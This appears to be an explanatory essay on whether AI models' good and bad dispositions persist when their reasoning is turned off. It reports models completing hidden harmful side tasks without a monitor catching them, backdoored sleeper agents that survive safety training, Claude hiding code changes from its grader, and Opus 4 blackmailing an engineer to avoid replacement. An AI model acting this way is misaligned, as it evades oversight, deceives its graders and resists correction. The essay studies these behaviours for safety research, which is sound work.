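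Monitors also catch less misconduct when they cannot read a model's reasoning. Anthropic tested whether its models, while doing their assigned work, could complete a harmful side task, such as creating a secret entry point to a computer, without an automated monitor catching them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 almost never succeeded when the monitor could read their reasoning. When Anthropic hid the reasoning from the monitor, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time on one test, and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time. Haiku's rate was low partly because it often declined to try.

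These results show that a monitor may catch far less when it sees only a model's actions and answers, which is all it would see from an agent with thinking off. The operator of such an agent would rely more on its good conduct or its inability to plan. The models still reasoned in these tests, however, so the results don't show how well they would conceal a side task with thinking off.

### A harmful disposition that outlived its reasoning

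The closest experiment to a direct test involves a bad disposition instead of a good one. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained language models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt and to behave normally otherwise. This kind of hidden conditional behavior is known as a backdoor. For the question of persistence, three stages of the work matter:

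1. The researchers trained the harmful disposition together with written reasoning.
2. They distilled the reasoning away, so that the model showed the behavior without writing the reasoning first.
3. They put the model through safety training, and the behavior survived.

According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the safety training in the study included supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. In some cases this training taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in testing but still had the backdoor.

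The experiment shows that, after distillation, a model can keep a disposition taught with reasoning even when it answers without reasoning. The behavior also persisted through training aimed at removing it. A model that writes no suspicious reasoning may therefore still have a harmful disposition, and in principle a helpful disposition could persist in the same way.

But the second stage trained the model to act without the trace, so the experiment shows persistence only with that training. It doesn't show what would have happened if the researchers had just switched the reasoning off after the first stage, as an operator does when turning off thinking in a model trained with deliberative alignment. Survival through the third stage is also a different property from survival without a trace, because a model could keep a disposition through any amount of further training and still need to write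 out its reasoning to act on it.

There is reason to doubt that good dispositions would persist as well as backdoors when a model answers without reasoning. A backdoor is a simple rule to do the harmful thing if a trigger is present, and the model can detect the trigger as it reads, just as it can detect a plain harmful request. The rule "Don't deceive the people in charge" has no single trigger. It applies in very different situations, and deciding whether it applies may be the hard part.

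A backdoor is also protected from later training. Ordinary safety training uses prompts without the trigger, on which the model already behaves well, so it may barely change the hidden behavior. Honest conduct lacks this protection because a model has to show it in every task. If reinforcement learning rewards a coding agent for passing tests, and concealing a shortcut sometimes helps it pass, the training rewards dishonesty. Anthropic saw something like this during training, when Claude hid code changes from the automated system that graded its work.

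However, developers can keep reinforcing good behavior, whereas nobody reinforced the backdoor during safety training. A good disposition could therefore be more durable than the comparison suggests, provided the later training covers the mode operators will use.

### Claude with thinking on and off

Anthropic's Claude models since Claude Sonnet 3.7 can run with thinking on or off. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports several safety results separately for each mode. The table gives each rate with thinking off, then on, and lower is better in every column. The first column is the share of plain harmful requests that got a harmful response, calculated from the card's harmless response rates. In the last column, a prompt counts as jailbroken if at least one of several techniques succeeded.

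| Model | Harmful requests answered harmfully | Harmless requests refused | StrongREJECT prompts jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.08% / 1.06% | 0.12% / 0.02% | 18.21% / 2.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.41% / 0.60% | 0.43% / 0.03% | 6.71% / 2.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.73% / 0.35% | 0.64% / 0.26% | 31.95% / 10.22% |

Thinking reduced both kinds of error in all three models, whereas none of the four open models that Ri and colleagues tested improved on both harmful and harmless prompts when it reasoned. But Anthropic's plain prompts were much easier than theirs, and thinking changed the results on them by about one percentage point or less. Without thinking, all three models responded safely to about 98% or more of the plain harmful requests.

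With thinking off, jailbreaks succeeded on about eight times as many StrongREJECT prompts for Opus 4 and three times as many for the other two models. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had identical rates with thinking on, but with thinking off, Opus 4's rate was nearly three times Sonnet 4's. An evaluation run only with thinking on would not have shown this difference. Anthropic also found that in longer conversations, thinking helped the models make better safety decisions in complex scenarios, especially on cybersecurity and self-harm.

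These figures aren't enough to calculate a persistence ratio. The card attributes the models' good behavior to human feedback, Constitutional AI and training in selected character traits, and doesn't describe a method like deliberative alignment. It also gives no scores on these tests from before the safety training. Anthropic has "helpful-only" versions of the models, without harmlessness training, and tested them in both modes where possible to measure dangerous capabilities. Running the refusal tests on those versions could help supply the missing scores.

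The evidence on misconduct by the model itself is much more limited. In the card's best-known scenario, Opus 4 works as an assistant at a fictional company and learns from emails that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair. Opus 4 tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic does not report separate rates for runs with and without thinking. Opus 4 also nearly always described its extreme actions openly, so the blackmail was not covert.

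Some measures of deception can't be repeated with thinking off because they use the reasoning trace as evidence. Anthropic ran classifiers over reasoning text from training and found signs of deception in 0.15% of Opus 4's outputs, mostly cases where the model expressed doubts in its trace that it left out of its answer. In a test of dangerous biological knowledge, a helpful-only version planned to hold back detail for safety reasons in about 2% of its traces. With thinking off, an answer that left out detail on purpose would look like ignorance.

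Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an adaptive mode in which the model decides how much to think about each request, along with four effort settings. At the default setting, high, the model thinks before most answers, and the other settings make it more or less selective. At low effort, an operator gets a mix of reasoned and direct answers. Because the model chooses between them before it has reasoned about the request, it might answer directly when only reasoning would reveal the danger.

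The same card reports that Opus 4.6 became better at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting a monitor's attention. In 2025, Opus 4 had consistently failed when told to do something harmful subtly. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned behavior would cause catastrophic harm from very low to low, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It did so because it was more uncertain after incidents in cybersecurity testing, not because of a result about thinking modes.

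Anthropic's October summaries of Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 compared some results with and without the claude.ai system prompt, but not with thinking on and off. In one test, Sonnet 5.5 summarized the work in records of sessions where Claude had hidden code changes, and it mentioned the changes 96.2% of the time. This is a good test of honesty about a covert act, and it would be easy to run with thinking on and off.

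### Teaching reasons without a trace

After Opus 4, Anthropic looked for training that would prevent behavior such as blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and tested each version in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often the models took the unethical option, averaged over the three types of scenario.

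| Added training data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar scenarios, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | about 3% |
| The same method, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Demonstrations of good behavior helped only a little, even though the training scenarios were very similar to the test. To get responses with better reasoning, the researchers added system prompt instructions, such as to act openly and respect established rules, then removed them before training. OpenAI similarly deletes the safety specification in deliberative alignment.

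All these datasets had extended thinking turned off, so the added data contained no reasoning traces. The "reasoning" was an explanation in the visible answer. Training on this data still improved Claude's behavior, which is encouraging for good conduct in direct answers.

But the model could still write out its reasoning. In one published training example, the assistant lists its ethical obligations and then says what it should do. In an excerpt from the blackmail test after training on the advice data, the model considers five options, rejects blackmail as a betrayal of basic principles and accepts its shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues describe no results comparing the trained model with and without such text. The low rates might therefore depend on the model writing out its reasons before it acts, whether in a trace or in its answer. An agent that issues a command without writing anything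 first could behave differently.

The advice data makes a habit of format alone a less likely explanation. In those examples, a user describes a dilemma and Claude explains how to handle it without taking any action, whereas in the test Claude faces the dilemma itself and acts through software tools. The quality of the explanations had a large effect. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrites each response to fit its constitution (Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave), the misalignment rate was 19%.

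In another set of experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They count it as an advantage that such documents can show careful thinking without training the model on scratchpad reasoning. Of the methods they tried, this one seems least likely to make good behavior depend on written reasoning. The improvement also lasted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks, which suggests that a good disposition can survive later training, at least when that training encourages similar behavior.

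Other results show how narrow the effects of alignment training can be. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone. In situations very different from its training, however, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. In a research sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI had a name other than Claude.

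In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who looked for exceptions to this pattern and also reported failures. Lindsey's account weakens any assumption that good conduct will carry over to a setting where it hasn't been tested.

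If a different name can weaken good behavior, removing the reasoning trace might too, since it also changes the setting. For Claude, however, the risk could be greater when it does reason. The ethical training examples had thinking turned off, so good behavior may have to carry over from direct answers to answers given after a trace.
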